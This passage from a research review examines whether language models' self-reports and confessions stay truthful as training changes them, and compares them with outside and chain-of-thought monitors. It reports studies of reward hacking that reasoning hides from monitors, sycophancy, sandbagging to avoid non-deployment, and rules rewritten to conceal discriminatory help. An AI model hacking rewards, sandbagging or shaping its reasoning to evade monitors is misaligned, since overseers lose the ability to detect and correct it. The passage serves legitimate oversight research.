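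Slow drift would be even harder to follow, because the adapters report the size of a change poorly. On new models and categories, the delta-aware adapter's macro-F1 across the five labels was 32.5% for Qwen and 15.2% for Gemma, so a developer could not rely on its answers to tell a slight shift from a substantial one.

Reinforcement learning often updates all of a model's weights, but the adapters were mostly trained and tested on copies made with LoRA. Goel and colleagues found that an adapter trained on the simplest LoRA changes also worked on larger ones. On copies with fully updated weights, it still did well for Gemma3-4B but clearly worse for Qwen3-4B. The delta-aware version also needs Δh as a separate quantity. A LoRA fine-tune provides this automatically, but after a full update the developer would have to keep the original weights and compute Δh.

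There is almost no evidence from models trained with reinforcement learning. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on 68 models from outside its training categories and describe none of them as trained with reinforcement learning. The AuditBench models and the reward-model sycophant were trained with imitation and with methods that learn from fixed sets of better and worse responses. Of the 213 models that Yoshida and colleagues used, 18 have names that include GRPO or GSPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, and all 18 were in the training set. None of the 21 test models has a name that indicates reinforcement learning, though names don't always show how a model was trained.

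Eleven of the 18 models are successive checkpoints of a single run, from step 60 to step 500. Yoshida and colleagues pooled the checkpoints' results with those of the other models. A researcher could retrain the adapter without these checkpoints, question them in order, and compare their answers with the shifts already measured. This would directly test whether the reports track a model's changes during reinforcement learning, at least for the 13 safety categories.

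## Does a model report on itself better than an outside monitor can?

A developer who wants written reports on a changing model could train a second model to write them from the same examples. The second model could be more capable than the one it describes, and the reinforcement learning run wouldn't change its weights. If it described the changing model equally well, self-reports would offer no special benefit. The case for self-reports is stronger if a model has *privileged access*, an advantage in describing itself over an outside model given the same data. Yoshida and colleagues' comparison of adapters with a probe doesn't settle whether models have this advantage, because both methods used the altered model's internals.

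Binder and colleagues devised the usual test. Researchers train one model to predict its own behavior, train a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same records, and compare the two on new cases. If the first model is more accurate, it is probably using information that the records don't contain.

The test can only find an advantage where models behave differently from one another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates how much of a model's behavior is its own as

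model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.80 and c is 0.95, the share is 29%. An outside model could predict the rest by describing a typical language model. The 29% is an upper limit, since a model may have stable habits it cannot report.

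### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role, the *observer*, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never sees these exchanges. Keeping the roles separate lets the researchers reward the observer for accuracy alone while they continue to train the assistant for other things.

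Questions placed before the assistant's response are about what it will do, and questions placed after are about what it did. The first stage of training used about 25,000 examples of each type. For questions about the future, the researchers sampled five responses to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions with answers that were supposed to fit at least four of them. For questions about the past, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to sound like a disappointed museum educator, and Haiku wrote a question and answer about the resulting response. The observer saw the response without the instruction. In 15.2% of the hidden-instruction examples, the label was wrong because the answer quoted a different response from the one shown.

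The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, it read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted how often the assistant would show some behavior after the edit. The researchers measured the true rate by running the edited prompt ten times. The main part of the reward was

reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the predicted rate and y is the measured one, moved slightly toward the middle because ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the behavior appeared in two of ten responses, y is 0.23. A prediction of 20% then earns 0.999 and a prediction of 90% earns 0.55. In the other task, the observer had to pick the description of the assistant's response from a list in which the wrong options described responses by four other models. General knowledge of chatbots is less useful here, because every option is something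 a chatbot really wrote.

Throughout both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep its ordinary responses close to the original Qwen's, for much the same reason that Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty.

### The comparison with other monitors

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior that its training had not targeted. The original Qwen wrote the responses without a chain of thought. Each monitor answered a short question about a response without reasoning first, and the researchers used the probabilities of the possible answers as scores.

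| Monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given similar training, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Transcript monitor (GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the original assistant | 0.776 |

The next table breaks the results down by test. It includes an improved version of honesty training, with a prompt to answer truthfully in a specially marked channel, and two outside models that received the observer's training data.

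| Test (number of items) | Observer | Honesty training with prompt | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (1,500) | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Lying under pressure (146) | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking (40) | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| False claims about itself (400) | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage (262) | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
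| Mean | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

The sycophancy test used moral judgments of users' stories. The researchers sampled the assistant's verdicts with and without the user's opinion, and chose items so that the opinion had changed the verdict in half of them. Such a change is hard to detect from a transcript. On a set of 400 items, GLM-5.3 scored 0.697, while asking the assistant a follow-up question scored 0.754. The original Qwen scored only 0.608 when it read the conversation as plain text, so the right weights were not enough without the training.

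In the lying test, the researchers put a sentence, such as one about building a weapon, before a biology or chemistry question. They counted a response as a lie if the assistant reliably chose a different answer without the sentence. The label shows that the answer changed, but not that the assistant meant to deceive anyone.

The reward hacking items came from 20 attempts at programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. From each attempt, the researchers took the first action that gamed the tests and the last innocent action before it. The observer's 0.985 means that it scored the hack above the innocent action in about 394 of the 400 possible pairs. With only 20 hacks, scoring one of them below every innocent action would lower the result by 0.05, more than the gap between the observer and honesty training.

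The false claims included having run code that never ran and being a "flesh-and-blood player" in an online game. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these, slightly above the observer. A monitor can recognize such lies without access to the chatbot's internals, as long as it can tell that a chatbot wrote the text.

*Value leakage* is the influence of a model's preferences on answers that should be purely factual. The assistant estimated quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes, and the observer predicted whether the estimates would shift if, say, a high one meant a donation to a bad cause. The observer's entire lead over prompted honesty training comes from this test, since both average about 0.91 on the other four. The test is also narrow, with all of its items drawn from nine estimation questions. However, the comparison somewhat favors honesty training, because the researchers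 picked the best of nine honesty-trained versions by their scores on these same tests and did no comparable prompt tuning for the observer.

The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 also disappears when both models reason before stating a probability. The observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. Reinforcement learning had raised the observer's score in this mode from 0.719, while its average reasoning grew from 600 to 1,700 tokens. The researchers suspect that the answer format explains most of the drop from 0.907 to 0.823, because a single stated percentage is coarser than the underlying probabilities. The observer's quick answers are therefore more useful to a developer.

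An activation oracle beat the observer at predicting features of a response when the monitors saw only the prompt. The oracle got 71% right, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle's training had included predicting responses, which may have helped.

### What the outside models show

The researchers trained Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, both larger than Qwen, to test whether the observer's success came from its training data alone. They report means of 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron 3 Super, but the Inkling-Small mean is higher than any of its detailed results, which reach at most 0.663. They conclude that privileged access improves oversight.

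The gap of more than 0.2 is too large to attribute to privileged access, because the outside models also did poorly on a task that doesn't require it. They scored 0.627 and 0.562 on the false claims, which GLM-5.3 identified almost perfectly with no special training, so something else must have held them back. They may have adapted poorly to the unfamiliar observer role, or to training examples chosen for Qwen. Inkling-Small also seems to have had trouble with the answer format, since on half of the value leakage test it always put less than 95% of its probability on the permitted answers. The study gives no scores for either outside model before this training, so we can't tell whether the training helped or harmed them.

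The control rules out one alternative explanation, that training on these examples would turn any capable model into a good monitor of Qwen, but it does not show that the observer has something a good outside monitor would lack. A fairer test would train GLM-5.3 on the same data, with questions in a format it already handles well. Inkling-Small also scored higher than the observer on lying (0.851 versus 0.814), which is another reason not to treat the overall gap as a measure of self-knowledge.

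The researchers are cautious about the mechanism because all the training labels describe visible behavior, so the observer may simply have learned a good model of the assistant. They propose altering the assistant's internal states directly to test whether the observer can report anything that never appears in the output.

### A more transparent assistant

Observer training also changed the assistant. Every rival method did better on average on new responses from the trained assistant than on responses from the original assistant. Follow-up questions improved the most, from 0.776 to 0.892, almost matching the observer's 0.899. Activation oracles rose from 0.796 to 0.849, and GLM-5.3 from 0.828 to 0.848.

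The assistant may have begun to misbehave more obviously, it may have picked up the observer's skill at self-report, or its activations may have become easier to decode. GLM-5.3 reads only the text and gained the least, which counts against more obvious misbehavior as the main cause. The oracles' results suggest that the activations changed. Their sycophancy score rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training but barely moved after honesty training, to 0.639.

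Part of the gain could also come from a change in the test items. Of 1,721 stories on which the original assistant was sycophantic, the trained one was clearly sycophantic on only 43.8%. On most of the rest, its behavior was too inconsistent to label, so those stories dropped out of the test. The remaining stories may have been easier to judge.

The observer's 0.899 on the altered assistant is encouraging for monitoring training runs, since its labels described the original. But the assistant changed as a side effect of training the observer, not because it was rewarded for misbehavior. The study did not test an assistant drifting under reinforcement learning, or one fine-tuned to hide an objective. It covers one model, includes no comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring, and scores only choices among fixed answers, so the accuracy of the observer's free-form reports is unknown. The researchers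 also advise against using those reports to reward the assistant.

### The evidence for privileged access

For a cleaner comparison on the hint task, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same explanations of Qwen's behavior. Qwen got 83.4% of new explanations exactly right, and Llama got 58.1%. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1% at predicting the results of activation patching inside Qwen.

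In their remaining experiment, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. An explainer received a direction from the target's activations and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. A judge scored how closely each description matched a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |
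| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained translation of the activations | 74.1 |

The 70B model did worst, so its greater capability did not make up for being a different model from the target. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, did as well as the target itself. The 70B model did nearly as well after the researchers trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's. Having similar activations mattered here, and a model can have them without being the target.

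Singh and colleagues argue that results like these follow from the architecture, because a model already works with its own kind of activations, while any other model has to learn to translate them. They see no reason to call this introspection. This explanation fits the experiments in which the explainer receives activations as input. It fits the hint task less well, because the gap between the two explainers was widest there even though both read only text.

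A simpler explanation of the hint result is that Qwen can work out how it would answer the question without the hint. This is likely to produce Qwen's answer, whereas Llama would produce its own by the same method. Singh and colleagues call this *self-simulation* in discussing Binder and colleagues' results. They accept that it is a form of privileged access but deny that it is introspection.

### What the skeptics tested

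Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input, and it must come from a representation *of* the model's own processing, not merely from the processing itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

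Their experiments on labels derived from a model's activations address whether the model needs internal information to predict those labels. Simple classifiers could predict the labels from the input. They also scrambled the data used to define the labels, so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text. The models could still have succeeded by using their activations, but their accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

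Singh and colleagues also tested whether open models could reproduce a finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that Claude models can sometimes detect when a researcher injects a concept into their activations. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept, with no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. They still could not tell the two apart when they were given the option to attribute the change to the prompt. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

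These results are a good reason to distrust untrained self-reports, but they are much weaker evidence about the observer or about trained explanations, because Singh and colleagues deliberately left out models fine-tuned for self-report. They think models could probably learn to distinguish injections from prompts, but that the training might create a mechanism specific to that task instead of revealing a general ability.

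Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices, such as which condo to buy, according to randomly chosen weights for features of the options. The correlation between the weights the model reported and those it used was 0.54, rising to 0.74 after training on accurate reports. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense and must have drawn on something it had learned about itself. Singh and colleagues object that the model could be recalling a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing a decision as it happens.

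A developer doesn't need to resolve that objection, because a report based on self-simulation or a stored fact is as useful as one based on introspection, provided that it is correct and stays correct as the model changes. But the developer does need the first condition, an advantage over outsiders, and other experiments challenge Li and colleagues more seriously on that point.

### Experiments that disagree

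Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with questions about edits to real conversations. To predict each model's behavior, they trained both models on the same 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other did. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the transcripts but received no training on the task.

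Karvonen and colleagues do not know why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found none on hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They also suggest that a model may first have to learn how it generally behaves, which takes more data when the questions are so varied. Another difference is that Karvonen and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, whereas Li and colleagues' explainers also had to name the new answer, which is where self-simulation should help most. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen still led Llama by 87.0 to 70.5 in macro-F1 when Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change.

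Several other studies find little or no advantage for self-reports. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models from three open families to answer questions about themselves. The models improved overall, but tests across models showed no consistent advantage for a model describing itself. *The Quine Test* (2026) found no detectable difference between written descriptions of models based on self-observation and those written by an outside observer with the same information and prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

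On the other side, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies even without training for it, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. The largest test of untrained explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with explanations. A second model then predicted the first one's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. They measured

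gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of one-third. They then swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The original explanations gave higher gains in all five families they compared, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

That advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from outside models still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the decision. The outside models had not studied the model they were explaining, and one that had might have done as well as the model itself. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were misleading enough to make every predictor wrong.

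The experiments make it likely that some models have an advantage on some questions about themselves, especially when the answer depends on what that particular model would say. They don't support assuming the same for a new model or a new kind of question.

### When the model keeps changing

In all of these comparisons, the outside model has an up-to-date record of the behavior it has to predict. Keeping such a record during a training run requires repeatedly testing the model being trained. An outside model trained only at the start would keep predicting the behavior of the starting checkpoint.

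In Guo and colleagues' test with invented science questions, the copy of Qwen that had not learned the new answers could only guess, like an outside model with old data. By Binder and colleagues' standard, this is not evidence of privileged access, because the copy had less information. The result still matters for monitoring, because a developer lacks the same information.

A transcript monitor such as GLM-5.3 avoids the problem in another way, by judging each new response as it comes without needing labels. It is therefore the baseline that self-reports have to beat during a run, especially on behavior such as sycophancy that leaves little evidence in a single transcript. None of these studies compares the two on a model whose behavior is changing under reinforcement learning.

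## Do reports stay truthful while training rewards the misbehavior?

Guo and colleagues found that explanations follow behavior when a model learns by imitating fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, a flawed reward can favor exactly the behavior that an honest report would expose. The mildest case is a run in which the reward depends only on the task and no monitor's verdict feeds into it. Some developers already train this way. OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag training samples without changing their rewards, as Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?*

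This kind of reward neither penalizes nor encourages mentioning a hack. Whether reports stay truthful therefore depends on what the model tended to write before the training run and on whether developers add a separate reward for honesty.

### Reasoning that follows the prompt, answers that follow the reward

To see what happens without any such addition, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built three tasks. Each has a true reward that matches the instructions and a flawed reward that contradicts them:

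| Task | Instruction | True reward favors | Flawed reward favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Write at most a given number of words | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses fairly | A 50–50 split, on pairs that people liked equally | A 90–10 split for the response labeled as Gemini's |
| Coding | Write code that passes every test | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

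The researchers trained two copies of each of three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. One copy learned from the true reward and the other from the flawed reward. Both were trained on the same prompts, so any systematic difference in their reasoning came from the reward.

By the end of training, the copies with the flawed reward were hacking in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the others. GPT-5.6 Luna read the instruction, the prompt and the reasoning, and flagged only 18% of the hacking responses. The average score on a version of Guan and colleagues' g-mean² was 0.13, lower than random guessing would score.

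On the length task, models sometimes wrote three times the limit while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code." A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, did even worse than the stronger one on both tasks. On the judging task, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one, because the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response.

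Reasoning can cause a hack without revealing it. Yan and Hewitt gave the untrained models reasoning from the copies that had learned to write too much, and let them finish the response. The untrained models then exceeded the length limit about 90% of the time. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which was enough to produce a long answer, but the monitor usually didn't flag it.

These figures measure only what the reasoning reveals, because the monitor never saw the answers. A developer could have caught every length hack by counting words. The judging task is closer to sycophancy, because a lopsided score may be fair in any one case and the bias shows only across many pairs. Monitorability scores on that task were between 0.01 and 0.04.

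An 18% detection rate can still be enough to notice that a model is hacking more often. Suppose a monitor catches 18% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest responses. If hacks rose from none to 87% of responses, the share of responses it flags would rise from 2% to about 16%, which would be easy to notice. But on the judging task, a monitor that catches about 2% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest responses would flag about 2% of responses however common hacks became.

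This failure can also occur when the prompt and the reward don't conflict. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers, monitorability fell further for two of the three models. It rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed even more topics and so revealed the length of the answer.

Baker and colleagues saw the opposite in one of their runs, where a model's reasoning became more explicit about cheating during training. The amount of planning a hack takes probably explains much of the difference. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning. One of their rewards favored agreeing with a user's delusional idea, but only if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to agree with the trusting users and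 correct the skeptical ones, and its reasoning rarely mentioned why it treated them differently.

Results also vary between models. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examines checkpoints that other researchers had trained with rewards for hacking. As training went on, the rate at which a monitor detected that a subtle nudge had changed the model's code fell from 75% to 25% for OLMo but stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS. The samples were small, and the paper presents the comparison only as an illustration.

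### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt noticed that their models discussed whatever the prompt discussed. Their remedy, *reward description training*, therefore puts a description of the reward into the prompt. The developer doesn't have to know about the flaw in advance, because the description comes from an ordinary training run:

1. Every ten steps, the model answers the same 50 prompts several times, and the developer saves the answers with their rewards.
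2. After the run, another model sees answers to the five prompts with the most varied rewards. It proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favors.
3. The developer puts each description into the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
4. A second run starts from the untrained model, with the description in the prompt for half of the rollouts.

The update in the second run treats every rollout as if the description had never been there. In simplified form, it minimizes

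loss = −E[r · log p(c, o | q)],

where q is the ordinary prompt, c and o are the reasoning and output that the model wrote, and r is the reward. The model thus learns to bring up the reward by itself. Half of the rollouts go without the description because, in early trials, nearly every rollout that had it mentioned the reward. Rollouts with high and low scores then looked alike in this respect, so training had no reason to favor the mention.

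The descriptions were often accurate. According to one, the reward favored Gemini's response "regardless of response quality." After the second run, the reasoning included lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution," and the monitor flagged 85% of hacking responses instead of 18%.

The size of the improvement depends on what counts as a correct alarm. The average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37 when the monitor had to identify the responses that actually hacked, and from 0.17 to 0.59 when it only had to identify the copy that learned from the flawed reward. The two measures differ most on coding. A model that sets out to write buggy code and fails all ten tests earns no reward, so its response doesn't count as a hack even though the monitor correctly identified its intention.

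Some of the new false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor. On the judging task, the *true* reward was described as favoring an exact tie regardless of response quality. This was correct, since the researchers had chosen only pairs that people liked equally. But a model that repeats this description in its reasoning sounds like an unfair judge, so the monitor often flagged the honest copies.

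The remedy requires a second training run, and the model has to learn the hack in the first run before anyone can describe it. The description may then be more useful than the second run. A developer who learns from it that the reward favors Gemini can fix the reward and doesn't need to train a model that reports the bias.

Biddulph and Carroll obtain a similar description without updating any weights. In their method, one model performs the task under a system prompt while a second model repeatedly rewrites that prompt to raise the reward. The prompts that produced frequent hacking often described the hack in detail, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. In most runs, the researchers had told the second model to look for hacks, but they report an advantage without this instruction too. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160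 times as many responses to converge, so a developer could use the method to find out with relatively few responses which behavior a reward encourages, though not what a particular checkpoint has learned.

### Teaching the model to admit things first

Developers can also train a model to be honest before training it on the flawed reward. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes *verbalization fine-tuning*, which trains a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a cue has influenced its answer.

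They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and seven cues that pointed to wrong answers on MMLU questions, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favored option A. For two of the cues, they collected cases where the cue changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. To make training examples from these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 lightly edited the reasoning the model had given for the same question without the cue, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the wrong answer. When the cue had made no difference, the training example kept the ordinary reasoning.

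Reinforcement learning followed, with all seven cues. On nine-tenths of the questions, the reward was 1 for the wrong answer that the cue suggested. On the rest, which had no cue, it was 1 for the correct answer. Neither the reward nor any monitor took the admissions into account. The main measure was

undetected hacks = (1 − admission rate) × cue influence rate,

where the cue influence rate is the share of all responses that follow the cue because of the cue, and the admission rate is the share of those responses that acknowledge it.

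The researchers compared verbalization fine-tuning with two baselines. One model went straight to reinforcement learning. The other first had *debiasing* training, which taught it to reason as if the cue were absent. The results are averages over the five cues that the preparatory training had not covered:

| Preparation | Undetected hacks before RL | Admission rate before RL | Admission rate after RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
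|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Debiasing | 2.5% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 6% | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. Debiasing had looked best in tests before the run because it made the cues less influential, so a developer relying on those tests would have chosen it. But the reward soon reversed that effect, and debiasing turned out to be the worst method because the debiased model almost never mentioned the cues.

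The admission rate rose from 43% to 94% even though nothing directly rewarded admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already talks about cues can learn the hack more easily by reasoning about them openly. Suppose that, early in the run, responses that mention a cue follow it 90% of the time, and other responses follow it 30% of the time. Responses that mention the cue then get three times as much reward on average, so training reinforces the admission along with the answer. This advantage disappears once the model follows the cue just as often without mentioning it. The method may therefore work because the model learns to admit the hack while learning the hack, and it is unclear whether the habit would survive a much longer run.

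The researchers left three cues out of reinforcement learning as well, to test whether the effect extended to them. The models still became much more likely to follow these cues. Undetected hacks on them made up 15% of responses after verbalization fine-tuning, compared with 63% and 66% for the baselines.

The admissions have a serious defect as a way to track drift, because during reinforcement learning the model began claiming influences that weren't there. Before reinforcement learning, it correctly made no such claim in 97% of the cases where the cue made no difference. Late in the run, it claimed to be influenced almost every time, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced answers, had fallen to 57%. If it was admitting 94% of real influences by then, it was also claiming an influence in about 80% of the cases without one. A developer watching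 the share of admissions rise would have seen the right direction of change, but part of the rise came from a change in how the model reports.

The researchers attribute this to their artificial environment, where nearly every cued answer was eventually a hack, so the best policy was to always admit to one. Balanced accuracy had reached 77% earlier in the run. With a more realistic mix of honest and dishonest answers, the model might keep distinguishing between them.

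The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, many named both the cue's answer and the answer the model would have given without the cue, as Guo and colleagues' explanations have to do. Afterwards, most only noted that there was a hint. The cues the model had not practiced on were fairly similar to the ones it had, and none of the hacks took much reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, a model that has learned to discuss hacks might discover some it would otherwise have missed.

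### A separate reward for confessing

Verbalization fine-tuning leaves honesty unrewarded during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers have tried rewarding it directly. After the model answers, they ask it for a *confession*, a report on where its answer fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

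A confession lists the objectives a good answer should have met, with a verdict and evidence for each. It also describes any uncertainties or judgment calls. The judge of the confession can make mistakes, just like the grader of the original answer, so we need some reason to expect that the model won't learn to deceive the judge too.

Barak and colleagues argue that admitting a hack is usually the easiest way to earn the honesty reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favors the hack. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, training still favors admitting the hack as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time. This should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the line of code that cheats, and checking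 one specific accusation takes less skill than searching an entire answer for faults.

In general, honesty pays if

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

The researchers tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a prescribed number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)," whatever the real count was. The judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same weak model also judged the confessions, yet the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model acknowledged that it had labeled its sentences with incorrect word counts.

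This is the most direct evidence that a report can become more truthful while the task reward trains a model to cheat. But miscounted words are a favorable case, because anyone can verify the admission once they know where to look. The inequality is harder to satisfy for a habit that leaves no evidence in a single response. If a model has judged a user's story a little too kindly, a denial will seem plausible, and the only evidence for an admission will be in another response that the judge can't see.

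In the post, models were less likely to confess after breaking a rule out of confusion than after breaking one deliberately. This is relevant to drift because many drifting habits probably resemble confusion more than deliberate cheating. A model that overuses a word or defers to users may not represent this as a fault.

The other failure came from a test of sandbagging, where the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it confessed less fully than before. In most of the cases that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not state that it had done so to stay below the threshold. For someone investigating a new behavior, that motive may be more important than the admission.

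On most of the other tests, training made confessions to real misbehavior clearer. More of them named the specific objective the model had violated, and fewer only expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because it rarely accused itself falsely even before training.

In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that read the confession often did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests check whether a hint or bias affected an answer. Barak and colleagues consider them a poor match for confessions, since being influenced by a hint isn't clearly an offense, and expect reward hacking to be a fairer comparison. They also concede that a fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

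Developers can use confessions throughout a run, even when the model writes no reasoning. The judge doesn't need correct labels, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training environments as well as special tests of honesty.

### Rewarding agreement

A judge of confessions has to work out what really happened in a response. In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's statement about itself with a response that it wrote separately. The score φ is high if the statement predicts the response, and training minimizes

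loss = −E[φ(explanation, behavior)].

Training can increase agreement between a model's statements and its behavior by changing the statements (*explanation training*) or the behavior (*behavior training*). A weight λ mixes the two, from 0 for explanation training only to 1 for behavior training only. Explanation training improved refusal predictions from 36% to 92%.

The cleanest demonstration uses imaginary coins, because φ is then an exact formula. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half of the coins, they never taught it to state that chance. Self-CTRL then asked for the chance and scored the answer p against a series of flips that the model had generated, with h heads and t tails:

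φ = [h · log p + t · log(1 − p)] / (h + t).

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, its reward is −0.61 for stating a 0.7 chance of heads, −0.69 for stating 0.5, and −0.76 for stating 0.9. The reward is therefore highest when the model reports its actual rate of heads. On coins that Self-CTRL had not used, the fit between stated and actual chances (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as good as training on the correct chances directly.

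Rewarding agreement could in principle keep reports truthful however the task reward changes the behavior, because the score always uses the model's current responses. The closest evidence comes from runs with λ = 0.5, where explanations and behavior changed together. The rate at which harmful requests succeeded fell from 15% to 3.5%, and the model's stated rules still predicted its refusals 91% of the time. However, the reward in these runs made the model's behavior safer and more consistent with its rules. No experiment in the study combined a task reward for misbehavior with the reward for agreement.

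Agreement is also easier to fake with written rules. Early versions of the method tended to collapse into a single principle, "be safe," which fits almost any response and so can't predict a particular one. The researchers then asked for specific criteria and replaced the single judge with a jury of eight copies of a model, each told to take a different ethical view.

Some examples from the final version are still troubling. One user asked the model to look through university applications for signs that minority candidates might not fit in. The original model complied, although its stated rule forbade promoting discrimination. After explanation training, the model still complied, but its stated rule now forbade only things like suicide instructions and explosives recipes, and the jury's score rose from 0 to a perfect 1.

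The new rule is truthful in a narrow sense, since the model no longer claims to refuse something it does, but it doesn't disclose that the model will help with discriminatory screening. In another example, the model was asked about requests concerning human control over AI and replied with a rule about credit card fraud and physical harm. All the jurors accepted this rule, even though they were told to reject irrelevant ones. A developer who watched only the agreement score would see an improvement, but might notice by comparing the rules from successive checkpoints that they no longer mention discrimination.

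Behavior training cut the success rate of harmful requests to 0.5%, but it trains the model to match its conduct to its report, so the report is no longer an independent check on what the model learns from the other rewards.

A related method rewards a model for mentioning factors that influenced its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports that a correlation between factors' actual influence and their disclosure rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Disclosure carried over to new tasks more readily than to new kinds of factor. Llama showed some transfer from randomly inserted words to users' opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Developers may therefore have to reward disclosure of each kind of factor they care about.

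### When the explanation has to please the grader

Unlike ordinary preference training, all of these methods separate a report's honesty from its appeal. In preference training, the grader reads the whole response, including any explanation, and scores it for how good it looks. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) examined how this affects explanations.

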